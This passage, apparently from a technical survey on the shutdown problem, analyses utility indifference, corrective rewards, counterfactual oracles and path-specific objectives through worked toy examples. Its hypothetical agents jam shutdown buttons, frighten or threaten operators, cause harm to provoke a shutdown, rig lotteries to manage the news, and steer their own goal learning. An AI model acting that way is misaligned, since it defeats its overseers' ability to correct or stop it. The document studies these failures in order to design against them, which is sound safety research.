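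| First action | Clips if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 100 | 0.3 | 70 + 0.3c |
| Jam the button | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Alarm the operators | 95 | 0.9 | 9.5 + 0.9c |

If c is below about 83, the agent does best to jam the button. This is an instance of Theorem 1, which states that an agent will accept a loss to prevent a press if the reward is low enough. If c is above about 101, the agent does best to alarm the operators. This is an instance of Theorem 2, which states that an agent will accept a loss to cause a press if the reward is high enough. Soares and colleagues think the second case could be very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get somebody else to press it.

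A reward c between 83 and 101 works here, but only because the agent loses 5 clips by manipulating. If it lost 1 clip, c would have to be between about 97 and 100.2. As the loss approaches zero, the safe range shrinks to 100, exactly what the agent can get if nobody presses the button.

That value also changes while the agent is running. Suppose the designers set c at 100 and the agent then acquires a second machine that raises its possible output to 150. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 100 = 135 and jamming it is worth 145, so c is too low. If a breakdown instead cuts the possible output to 50, c is too high, because leaving the button alone is worth 65 and alarming the operators is worth 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 100 = 94.5.

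*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves a related result without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. Roughly, suppose an agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. It will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects with one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) replies that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may do harm, so an agent that cares about what people want may prefer to stop once somebody asks. This reply doesn't help with an agent that cares only about paperclips, because the request gives it no reason to expect fewer paperclips if it carries on.

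### A correction that follows the agent's expectations

Soares and colleagues therefore replace the fixed reward with a correction term, f(a1), that depends on the agent's first action:

- if nobody presses the button, U = U_N
- if somebody does, U = U_S + f(a1)

where

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The first part of f gives the agent what it would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second part subtracts what the agent expects to get from U_S after a press, so it also has no reason to cause one.

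Suppose U_S is 1 if the factory agent shuts down and 0 if it carries on. If the agent leaves the button alone, f = 100 − 1 = 99. After a press, shutting down is worth 1 + 99 = 100 and carrying on is worth 0 + 99 = 99, so the agent shuts down. It expects 100 whether or not anybody presses the button. If it alarms the operators, f = 95 − 1 = 94, and it expects 95 either way. Jamming the button is also worth 95, which is less than 100, so the agent leaves the button alone. If a second machine raises the possible output to 150, f rises to 149 without any adjustment by the designers.

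We can calculate f even though its definition looks circular. Its value depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. But f adds the same amount to every second action, so it can't change which one is best. We can therefore work out the second action from U_S alone, and then f. This also proves Theorem 3, that after a press the agent acts exactly as if U_S were its goal.

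Theorem 4 is about the first action. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects E[U_N | no press; a1]. If somebody does, it expects

E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1],

because the two U_S terms cancel. The agent expects the same utility in both cases, so the probability of a press makes no difference. It chooses whichever first action gives the highest expected U_N *given that nobody presses the button*, and it won't give up any of this quantity to make a press more or less likely.

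It follows (Theorem 5) that the agent chooses its first action as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. If nobody does press it, the agent continues to maximise U_N. It may correctly predict a press, but it plans as if there won't be one. Suppose the operators press the button at noon on 99 days in 100. The agent can make 60 clips in the morning and none later, or spend the morning preparing and make 100 in the afternoon. It prepares, so on 99 days in 100 it makes no clips. For the same reason, it won't try to ensure that machines it builds will respond to the button.

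### The coin and the arm

The expectation "given no press" is conditional, and the agent can influence which cases meet the condition. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can just watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that will press its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Suppose nobody else touches the button and U_S is again 1 for shutting down.

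If the agent only watches, the absence of a press is no evidence about the coin, so the expected U_N given no press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10, and f = 10 − 1 = 9.

| First action | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 1 + 9 = 10, after shutting down | 10 |

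The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent's compensation for tails now equals the full value of heads. This is managing the news, and the agent will give up value to do it. If building the arm used up 4 units of value, the agent would still end up with 6 after either result, which is more than 5.

Theorem 4 still guarantees that the agent won't sacrifice expected U_N given no press to influence the button. But the arm raises that expectation by removing the bad cases from the average, so Conditions 2 and 3 both fail, even though the theorem seems to guarantee them.

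The better outcome can be as unlikely as we like. Suppose an untested process would triple the factory's output one time in 1,000 and otherwise wreck the machine. The agent can set an alarm that gets the operators to press the shutdown button if the machine fails. It then values the process at 300 clips, compared with 100 for an ordinary day, although the process will produce only 0.3 clips on average.

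The agent also has a motive to remove anything that causes a press after good news. If an arm is set up to press the button when the coin lands *heads*, the button stays unpressed only after tails, which is worth nothing. Removing the arm brings the agent's expected utility back up to 5. Operators can have the same effect as the arm, because U_N is only a flawed first attempt at capturing their goals, and an outcome the agent rates as excellent may alarm them into shutting it down. The agent would then have an incentive to change how they react.

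An agent that can't reach its button may arrange for people to press it. Suppose the factory's machine breaks down one day in four, leaving the agent with 40 clips instead of 100. It expects 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 85 clips. If it commits in advance to damaging the building after every breakdown, and the operators always respond by shutting it down, the button goes unpressed only on days when the machine works. With compensation for the presses, the agent then expects 100 clips, so it would give up almost 15 clips to set this up.

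Armstrong's original construction avoids the problem as long as the agent can't influence X. It compares only worlds with the same history, including the same result of the toss. Suppose a random device sits on the wire from the button. After tails, the arm presses the button and the signal almost always gets through. The agent's compensation is the value of a world where the coin also landed tails but the device blocked the signal, which is 0. The arm is therefore worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5, no more than watching. Soares and colleagues apply one correction to heads and tails together, which is safe only if a press is equally likely after both. Combining groups in Armstrong's version carries the same risk. If the agent could press the button itself and make the device block the signal only after heads, a single shift for both results would again give it 10 for tails.

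Soares and colleagues compare the arm-building to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the action would indicate about the world. They suggest some form of counterfactual reasoning as a fix.

### Indifference without control

An agent can also undermine its operators' control without managing the news. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an AI whose user is equally likely to want it to shut down or to continue. The AI gets extra reward on its task if it manipulates the user, but as a side effect, the user sometimes fails to request a shutdown they want. A utility-indifferent agent obeys every request it receives, but it still manipulates the user for the extra reward. The user's expected utility is then −1/4, compared with 0 for shutting the system down at the start.

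Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference gives the user control over shutdown under four conditions. An indifferent agent's first action must always leave the user ready to request a shutdown whenever one is needed. That action must also leave the agent able to obey. Each instruction must have some chance of being given whatever the agent does, since otherwise the correction term divides by zero. And shutting down must never leave the user with negative expected utility. The compensation doesn't ensure any of these conditions, so designers must establish them separately.

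### Compensation that comes too late

An agent may also avoid situations where someone could shut it down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies systems that try to learn a person's goals from the person's instructions but may contain a programming error. In its example, a system has the correct reward function with probability 0.9 and one with a sign error with probability 0.1. The person can order a shutdown only when the system is in a particular "button state", where it always obeys. The faulty system expects a high reward from a plan that, half the time, will reduce the person's reward by 50.

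Carey considers a naive form of utility indifference that pays the system, on shutting down, whatever it would have expected from carrying on *once it had reached the button state*. This makes shutting down as good as continuing from there, but it doesn't affect the choice of whether to go there in the first place. What happens depends on how the route around the button state compares:

- If the detour costs the system slightly more, the system goes through the button state and the person can stop it. With the right orders, the person gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.
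- If the detour pays slightly more, the system takes it and nobody can stop it. The person loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to the person, so the other 95% of cases cannot make up for this.

Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small cost, because the system might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources. Soares and colleagues' version has the same weakness. If the factory agent could melt down its button and make one extra clip from the metal, it would expect 101 clips instead of 100, so by Theorem 4 it would melt the button down.

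One could raise the compensation to match whatever the system could get by avoiding shutdown. But the system would then be exactly indifferent between going through the button state and going around it, so we often couldn't predict from the theory what it would do. Carey also considers letting the person break ties. The system would then defer to the person in every button state and whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

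### Corrective rewards for a change of goal

Compensation can also produce a seamless transition, in which an agent neither resists a change of goal nor prepares for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this with a single payment at the moment of change. The agent maximises reward R until time t and a different reward, R', from then on. Just after t, it receives a corrective reward

C = V*(R) − V(R').

Here V*(R) is the highest expected total of R that the agent could achieve from its current position, and V(R') is the total of R' it expects given how it will actually behave.

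Their Theorem 17 states that the agent acts optimally for R before the change and optimally for R' after it. Before the change, the agent expects to receive R' plus C. The term −V(R') cancels the reward it expects from R', leaving only V*(R), so it puts itself in the best position to maximise R. After the change, it can no longer affect C, so it maximises R'.

For the wristband robot, R consists of the penalties at the door and R' is the reward for serving drinks. Each guest with a wristband earns the robot 1 at the bar, but C subtracts that 1 before the robot starts serving. The robot therefore gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands, and only the penalties affect its choice at the door. These average 1/300 per guest if it judges age by looks and 1/200 if it gives everybody a wristband, so it judges by looks. Serving a guest with a wristband still earns 1 at the bar, so the robot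 serves them.

Armstrong's 2015 paper gives a similar formula for making an agent ignore a change in its utility function, and describes the consequences. Suppose an agent can make either 10 clips today or 12 tomorrow, and knows that its goal will change tonight from clips to staples. Because it ignores the change, it waits until tomorrow, but by then it no longer wants clips, so it never makes any. To make one more clip today, it would also use up all the wire it will need for staples. Armstrong describes such sacrifices as a feature of the method, since indifference requires them, but accepts that they may be undesirable.

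Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent also has no reason to keep the corrective reward C, since deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less, (1 − ε)V(R'), so that the agent keeps a fraction ε of what it will earn from R'. This fraction must be tiny. In the wristband example, giving a wristband to a guest who looks under age adds 0.99 to the robot's expected reward at the bar and subtracts 1/300 at the door. If ε is more than about 0.0034, the robot goes back to giving everybody a wristband.

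## Scoring the agent in a world where the variable is fixed

Another family of methods leaves compensation aside and has the agent compare its plans in a hypothetical world where its actions cannot affect the protected variable. The agent finds the plan that would earn the most there, then carries it out in the real world. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply three such methods to their wristband robot, using numbers small enough to work through by hand.

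### Why the robot gives everybody a wristband

The robot loses 1 point for each correction by a human at the door and gains 1 point for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband.

Suppose the robot judges guests by looks. It is wrong about one guest in three, and humans catch 1% of its mistakes, so penalties lower its expected score by 1/300 per guest. Half the guests get a wristband and then a drink, which adds 1/2. Its expected score per guest is therefore 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.50.

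If the robot gives everybody a wristband, it is wrong about half of them. Humans catch 1% of these mistakes, or one guest in 200, and take the wristband away. The other 199 get a drink, so the robot now expects 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

Switching to wristbands for everybody adds only 1/600 per guest in penalties, and it nearly doubles the number of drinks that earn a reward.

### Paying for what a default policy would have done

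In a *policy counterfactual*, the reward depends on the wristband the guest would have had if the robot had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke choose the default "always ask for identification". Under that policy, adults would get wristbands and teenagers would not. Serving a drink therefore gives a reward of 1 if the guest is an adult and −1 otherwise, whatever the guest is actually wearing.

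In general, let X be the real event, s the facts at the start (here, the guest's age) and h the history so far. The counterfactual event Y has probability

P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(X | s, default policy), summed over every possible s.

The robot can learn about s but cannot change it, and the robot's policy does not appear in the other factor. Y is therefore unriggable, even if X is riggable.

Judging by looks now earns the robot 50/300 per guest. If it gives everybody a wristband and serves them all, the adults and teenagers cancel out and it earns 0. If it gives everybody a wristband but serves only guests who look old enough, it earns 49/300, which is less than judging by looks because the extra wristbands bring penalties and no longer lead to any drinks. The robot never has to follow the default policy of always asking for identification, which would earn it -1 per guest.

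The designers need a suitable default and a model that can predict what it would have led to. If they had chosen "give everybody a wristband" as the default, 99% of teenagers would have kept theirs in the imagined world. Serving a teenager would then be worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the robot would serve them all.

Choosing a default is harder when the variable is a shutdown button. A commenter on *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, a forum post about a related method, considers the default "do nothing". People would probably never shut down an AI that did nothing, so the imagined button would almost never count as pressed.

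A policy counterfactual also takes away some of people's real control over the agent. If a manager removes an adult guest's wristband because the guest is drunk, the robot still gains by serving them. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method is unsuitable when people need to use X to control the agent in the actual world.

### Letting the real wristband count

The *causal counterfactual* restores that control. It replaces the riggable event with two unriggable ones:

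- a human checks the guest and finds valid identification
- a human checks the guest and finds none

Serving a drink adds 1 to the reward in the first case, subtracts 1 in the second, and doesn't change it if no human checks the guest.

The robot still responds to real wristbands, because a human check always leaves the wristband correct. If a guest arrives at the bar with a wristband, any human check must have found identification. Suppose the guest looked old enough, the robot gave them a wristband and no penalty followed. The chance that a human checked them and found identification is then only 2/299, but that makes serving the drink worth slightly more than refusing. If a guest has no wristband, any human check must have found no identification, so the robot refuses.

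At the door, the robot gains nothing from extra wristbands. One guest in 200 is an adult whom a human checks, and that guest gets a wristband and a drink whatever the robot decided. Drinks are therefore worth 1/200 per guest under either policy. After penalties, the robot's expected score per guest is 1/600 if it judges by looks and 0 if it gives everybody a wristband.

The agent must be unable to change the probabilities of the two substitute events, and each event must be at most as likely as the real outcome it stands for, whatever the agent does. Each must be statistically independent of the reward attached to it. Finally, at least one of them must remain possible after every history. Otherwise, if the robot found out that no human had checked a guest, it would become indifferent to whether it served that guest.

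When these conditions hold, Theorem 11 guarantees that once the real event is settled, the agent maximises the reward the designers attached to that outcome. The incentive may be weak, though. A robot learning by trial and error would have to detect an average difference of 1/600 among individual rewards and penalties of 1.

### Behaving as if a human checks everybody

Effective disbelief gives the same result at the door more simply. Let Z be the event that no human checks the guest. The designers keep the original reward but give it only when Z does not happen. The robot then acts as if a human will check every guest. In that imagined world, judging by looks earns 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, because humans catch every mistake. Giving everybody a wristband earns 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

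Theorem 13 implies that a robot with accurate beliefs would act the same way if it got a constant c whenever Z happened. Z has probability 0.99, so judging by looks would be worth 0.99c + 0.01 × 1/6, and giving everybody a wristband would be worth 0.99c + 0.01 × 0. Both totals include the same 0.99c, so the robot's choice is the same whether designers set c to 0 or 1,000.

This depends on the robot being unable to influence the checks. Suppose c is 0 and the robot can attract inspectors by acting suspiciously. Judging by looks is worth 1/6 times the chance of a check, so the robot would try to attract as many inspectors as possible. If c were 1, it would try to keep them away.

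### Predictions that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which applies effective disbelief to a system that only answers questions. Like Armstrong's 2015 oracle, it uses a small chance of erasing each answer, but it drops the compensation.

Usually, the oracle writes an answer, gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anybody reads it. Occasionally, a random device erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system then uses a hidden copy to score the prediction once the real outcome is known. The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the prediction. S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the oracle's expected score is highest when it predicts its expected value of F. One example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

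The oracle is scored only when its answer is erased. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it can't affect F. The oracle therefore scores best by predicting what F would be if nobody saw its prediction. A message that tricked readers into releasing the oracle would not raise its score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the predictions, the companies made profits from 0 to 25. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise make 6, an oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions could predict 10.5, and the profit would be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, and its error on erased answers fell to zero. But publishing that prediction raises the profit to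 7.8, so its published predictions remained wrong. Users get an accurate forecast of what would happen if nobody read it, and they have to work out the effect of publishing it themselves.

A causal influence diagram shows why the incentive disappears. Everitt and colleagues draw the oracle as a *twin network*, which contains two copies of the world with the same background conditions. In one copy people read the answer, and in the other nobody does. For the company forecasts, the arrows are:

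- background conditions → actual profit, and background conditions → profit if nobody reads
- prediction → actual profit
- prediction → reward, and profit if nobody reads → reward

The prediction affects the actual profit, but no arrow leads from the actual profit to the reward. The reward depends on the other profit, which the prediction cannot affect. No path therefore leads from the prediction through either profit to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive on either.

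The oracle learns only from erased answers, which makes training slow. If the device erases one answer in 100, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. Erasing more answers would speed this up but leave people with fewer answers to use. The oracle also can't train on an example until the real outcome is known, which may take months.

The automatic system must be able to find out the truth even though nobody has read the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody still has to test the treatment. People must also not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence the design was meant to remove.

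### Planning in an edited model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds the imagined world into the agent's planning. It uses two diagrams, one of the *learning world*, where the agent acts and collects data, and one of the *planning world*, a model the agent builds from those data at each step. Designers deliberately make parts of the planning world differ from reality. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs the same action in the learning world.

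One of his agents has a stop button that works in the learning world but has no effect in the planning world. The agent may predict that people will press the button, but in the planning world a press doesn't stop it from making paperclips, so it has no direct reason to prevent the press.

Another agent has a terminal through which people can replace its reward function. Suppose it can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a function that always returns 10^10000. An ordinary planner would enter the new function. It would fight people for the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning, because the reward is so large.

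Holtman removes this incentive by rerouting some arrows in the planning world. All future rewards there come from the function that is in the terminal *now*, so changing it later has no effect on the score. If the agent entered the huge function, it would only lose 10 paperclips. If people change the function, the agent builds a new planning world at the next step and uses the new function from then on. Holtman reports that this agent behaves identically to one he built earlier with a compensating term, but its safety properties are easier to see from the diagram.

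The same idea would work for the wristband robot. At the door, it would plan as if the pay at the bar did not depend on wristbands, so only the penalties would matter. At the bar, it would plan again using the wristbands that guests actually have.

Some incentives to interfere remain. The agent has no reason to change the terminal's signal, but it could still take the terminal apart to make paperclips from the metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a nearby supply of scrap that is easier to get. The agent might also threaten people to make them help with production. This would give it an indirect reason to block access to the stop button first, since that could make the threats more effective.

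### Learning a goal that the agent cannot steer

Some agents have to learn their goal while they act, so they may be able to influence what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues show that a policy counterfactual can make any such learning process uninfluenceable. They give the example of a reward function in an envelope. If the agent must maximise whatever function the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write its own. If it must maximise the function that somebody would have put there had they never switched the agent on, writing a new one doesn't change its goal.

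The method was tested in a small grid based on the example of a child choosing a career. Money is one square from the start and gives a banker a reward of 10. A stethoscope is one square away in the other direction and gives a doctor a reward of 1. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is next to the start and the mother is two squares away. An ordinary learner values both careers equally until it first asks a parent, then adopts the career that parent names. The counterfactual learner has the default policy "go to the mother", so its goal is always the career the mother would name. The table gives the average reward measured against that goal.

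| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answers at random | Asks the father and obeys: 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys: 5.0 |
| Random, but they always agree | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 |

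In the first row, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say, but it still walks over to ask because only her actual answer can turn its goal into "banker". It does this even though going straight to the money would be better whichever career was right. In the second row, it avoids both parents because either answer would reduce the reward it can get.

The counterfactual learner has no reason to do either, but its designers must settle the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to work out what would have happened.

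### Why the imagined world needs an intervention

Designers may think it is enough to make the variable's probability independent of the agent's action. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a forum post, suggests such a method. If B is the protected variable, it amounts to choosing the action a with the highest value of

Σ q(b) × E[U | a, B=b], summed over every value b,

where q(b) is a fixed probability that ignores the action. The agent can't gain by changing q. But the expectation still uses conditioning, so the agent can change *which* cases have B=b.

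A comment written three years later describes the resulting failure, in which the agent enters a lottery and makes sure somebody presses its shutdown button if it loses. Benja Fallenstein had discussed such plans in 2014 under the name "infinite improbability drives".

Suppose the wristband robot has a shutdown button. The designers fix the probability of a press at 0.1 and give shutdown a value of 0. On a normal night, the robot earns 500. It could instead spend the night on a lottery that pays 100,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise nothing, so the lottery is really worth 100. If the robot presses the button whenever it loses, the button stays unpressed only when it wins:

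| Plan | Score with conditioning | Score with intervention | What the robot really expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal night | 0.9 × 500 = 450 | 0.9 × 500 = 450 | 500 |
| Lottery, then press after a loss | 0.9 × 100,000 = 90,000 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 100 |

With conditioning, the robot chooses the lottery. The button will be pressed 999 times in 1,000, but the score still uses a probability of 0.1. This is managing the news, as with the arm that pressed a button after a coin landed tails. Replacing B=b with do(B=b) fixes the problem. Setting the button to "unpressed" by hand removes the lottery's influence on it, so the losing tickets stay in the average.

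The agent can exploit conditioning even without a lottery. A comment on *Double indifference is better indifference* describes an AI that makes paperclips unless somebody presses a button that switches it to staples. The AI receives between 1 and 10 units of material, with equal probability, and can then press the button itself. The formula gives a weight of one half to each button setting, pressed and not pressed. If every unit makes one object, the AI should expect 5.5 objects whatever it does. But if it presses the button only when it receives 10 units, the average is 10 given a press and 5 given no press, so its score is 7.5. It can therefore raise its score by controlling the button, without making any extra objects. The formula in the comment intervenes on the AI's policy, but it needs to intervene on the button too.

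The constant reward in Theorem 13 is safe without this change because it requires an unriggable event. After losing a lottery, the agent still can't affect the event's probability, so it can't use the event to hide the loss.

When the agent plays the lottery, some cases move from "unpressed" to "pressed" and others move the opposite way, but a single correction accounts only for the overall change. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* instead proposes grouping cases by their utility and correcting each group separately.

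### Is the switching problem solved?

The 2025 forum discussion *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* considers whether these repairs are enough. It reproduces material by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the early work on shutdown took place. They had looked for an AI that would let people switch it from one utility function to another, and they say that none of the proposed fixes worked. One fix was equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody could ever press the button, so the AI would frighten its user into pressing it after every setback.

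A commenter replied that utility indifference, with a known change to stop the agent from managing the news, fully solves the narrow problem of switching goals at any moment. In the example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. Pressing it also triggers a device that calculates how long each journey would take from Bob's current position in current traffic, then adjusts his pay to keep his expected reward the same. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral is 30, he gets an extra £10.

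This prevents the failure that the MIRI researchers describe. Suppose midnight is an hour away, and the bridge is 20 minutes away on clear roads or 40 in a traffic jam, with equal probability. Bob expects £30. If he arranges for a press whenever there is a jam, the device bases his pay on the 40-minute journey and he gets £20. He still expects £30 overall. A correction that averaged over all the cases without a press would pay him £40 after a jam too, which would give him a reason to cause the press.

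However, the calculation must use everything Bob knows. If he has seen a jam that the device missed, the device will pay him as if the roads were clear, and he can gain £20 by getting somebody to press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require designers to base all their methods on the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong.

Another participant in the same discussion asked what the MIRI researchers thought of a shutdown proposal by John Wentworth, which also uses interventions instead of conditional probabilities and seems to avoid the same failure. Others questioned the assumption that capable AIs will maximise expected utility.

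The commenter is right about the narrow problem if the calculation is accurate. But the MIRI researchers also wanted their AI to preserve the code that makes the switch and to put the same button into any AI it builds. Bob's pay gives him no reason to do either. As the commenter points out, he won't even spend one extra minute on a route that passes close to both destinations.

Fixed weights combined with an intervention can give an agent a reason to prepare. Suppose Bob would need 21 minutes to reach the bridge and 22 to reach the cathedral by the shared route, compared with 20 and 30 by the direct one. If the designers give each destination a weight of one half, he expects to need 21.5 minutes by the shared route and 25 by the direct one, so he takes the shared route. He still gains nothing by influencing Alice, because the weights do not depend on what she does.

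### The cost of planning for the wrong world

An agent that plans for an imagined world will make mistakes in the real one, even if it knows the difference. Suppose the wristband robot loses 0.1 for each guest it photographs, but the photograph spares it a loss of 0.2 if a human later checks that guest. With effective disbelief, the robot plans as if a check were certain, so it photographs everybody. Humans check only one guest in 100, so the robot loses 0.098 per photograph on average. Each photograph is in effect a bad bet that a human will check, and the robot accepts it for the same reason that it would accept an explicit bet on a check at any odds.

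Other errors concern how people behave. In Holtman's planning world, people cannot use the terminal to change the agent's future rewards. In one case from his earlier simulations, the simulated people attacked the agent because they had no working terminal. The real agent then planned for a conflict that real people had no reason to start.

An agent may also stop paying attention to the protected variable. A comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* considers fixing the probability that the shutdown button is pressed at its value under random actions. If people would not shut down an AI that acted at random, the agent will treat a press as very unlikely and use no resources to check the button. Another comment suggests updating the probability as the agent acts, so that it starts watching the button once it has done something that might lead to a press. Even then, it may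 not plan for this in advance.

Better scoring rules can reduce these problems, but *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows a limit. It considers bets that change what an agent gets if an event does or doesn't happen, without changing the event's probability. It proves that no agent can robustly and coherently make sensible choices between such bets while also meeting a weak condition for indifference to the event. Designers who require that kind of indifference must therefore expect the agent to make some bad bets, and should limit what it can stake on the event.

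## Counting only the effects that bypass the variable

An action can raise an agent's score directly or by changing the protected variable. Designers can reward only the direct effect by scoring each action with the variable held at a value that the action did not produce. The main design choice is where that value comes from.

### Taking the value from the agent's own habits

With the method in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, designers choose the probability of a button press in advance, and this probability may bear no relation to what the agent does. A slightly older rule takes the probability from the agent's behaviour. Chris Olah thought of the rule, and Jessica Taylor formalised it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016).

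Let A be the agent's action, B the protected variable and C the outcome. The agent may choose at random, so let d be the probabilities with which it picks its actions, and d′ an alternative set of probabilities. The score of the alternative is

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)),

where ~ means "drawn from". The protected variable responds to the agent's usual behaviour d. The outcome comes from the alternative d′, with the variable set by hand. The behaviour d is a solution if no alternative scores higher than d itself, so the agent cannot gain by acting differently while the variable stays as it is. A solution always exists, but it may require the agent to choose at random.

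Taylor's example is an AI with four possible actions. Its utility is the number of paperclips it makes, unless somebody presses the shutdown button, in which case its utility depends on how well it shuts down.

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility with the button unpressed | Utility with the button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
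| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is a solution. If the AI always makes 10 paperclips, the button is always pressed, so it would score more by shutting down. If it always shuts down, the button is never pressed, so it would score more by making paperclips. Destroying the button scores less than making 10 paperclips with the button unpressed, and pressing it scores less than shutting down with the button pressed.

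Let p be the probability of a button press. Shutting down scores 10p and making 10 paperclips scores 10(1 − p), so the two are equal when p is one half. Each then scores 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it. The AI therefore chooses between shutting down and making paperclips with equal probability, and it never presses or destroys the button.

The rule was meant to produce this behaviour, but the AI's real utility is 0 whichever action it takes. When it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button, and when it makes paperclips, somebody does press it. The score of 5 comes from pairing each action with a button setting that the action never leads to.

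Taylor also considers a game of ten steps, in which a human presses the button once the AI has made 8 paperclips. The utility is the number of paperclips if there is no press, and otherwise the number of steps the AI spends shut down. Taylor suggests that the AI could make 7 paperclips half the time and 8 the other half, then stop, for a score of 5. But the AI can see the button, so if a press has a fixed probability of one half, it does better to make 8 paperclips and look. It then shuts down for the last two steps if the button has been pressed, and makes two more paperclips if not. That scores ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6, so Taylor's mixture is not a solution. In the actual solution, the AI follows this plan with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down at the start. Both choices score 50/9, or about 5.6, but the AI actually gets only 10/9. Taylor looked for better rules for such games, but an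 agent would have some reason to replace each of the rules Taylor found.

The rule also makes an agent ignore warnings. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then the operators press a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if they press, a staple is worth 2 if they don't, and anything else is worth nothing. An agent that made a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails would earn 2.5 on average. Taylor's rule instead scores each action as if the button were set to "pressed" half the time, whatever the coin shows. A paperclip then scores 1.5 and a staple scores 1, so the agent always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average.

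This result is defensible, since the coin matters only through the button and the agent was told to ignore that channel. But designers usually want to stop an agent from *influencing* a button, and would like it to react to signs of a coming press. For example, an agent that sees the operators walking towards the button should start winding down its work safely.

### Taking the value from a default action

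Path-specific objectives, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, can keep such warnings. They use the value the protected variable would have had if the agent had taken a default action in the same circumstances.

The method divides the state of the world at each step into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which the agent may use freely. In a recommender, users' tastes could be delicate and their loyalty to the service robust, since winning loyalty through good recommendations is acceptable. Even if the reward leaves out Z, the agent could still gain by changing it, because Z and S affect each other.

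Designers may be unable to write a good reward for Z because they have no defensible ranking of its values, as with political opinions, or because they don't trust themselves to write one down. They may be unable to enforce the reward, because an agent that has rewritten its reward function will no longer be penalised for doing so. The law may forbid deliberately influencing Z, as with the market price of an asset. Or the designers may want a division of roles, such as the one in which judges are expected to apply the law whatever the political consequences.

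Path-specific objectives build on the "path-specific effect", which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. It compares an action a with a default action ā, but lets the difference between them spread only along chosen arrows of the causal graph. One can score an action in four steps:

1. Fix the random background factors.
2. Work out how Z would develop if the agent took ā now and then followed its expected policy. Record these values as Z_ā.
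3. Go back to the start, keep the same background factors, and have the agent take a. Wherever Z affects something, use the recorded values instead.
4. Add up the rewards from this second run.

The average over the background factors is the expected utility of a with Z set to Z_ā, which is a nested counterfactual. Pearl's effect also subtracts the utility of the default, which is the same for every action and so does not affect the choice.

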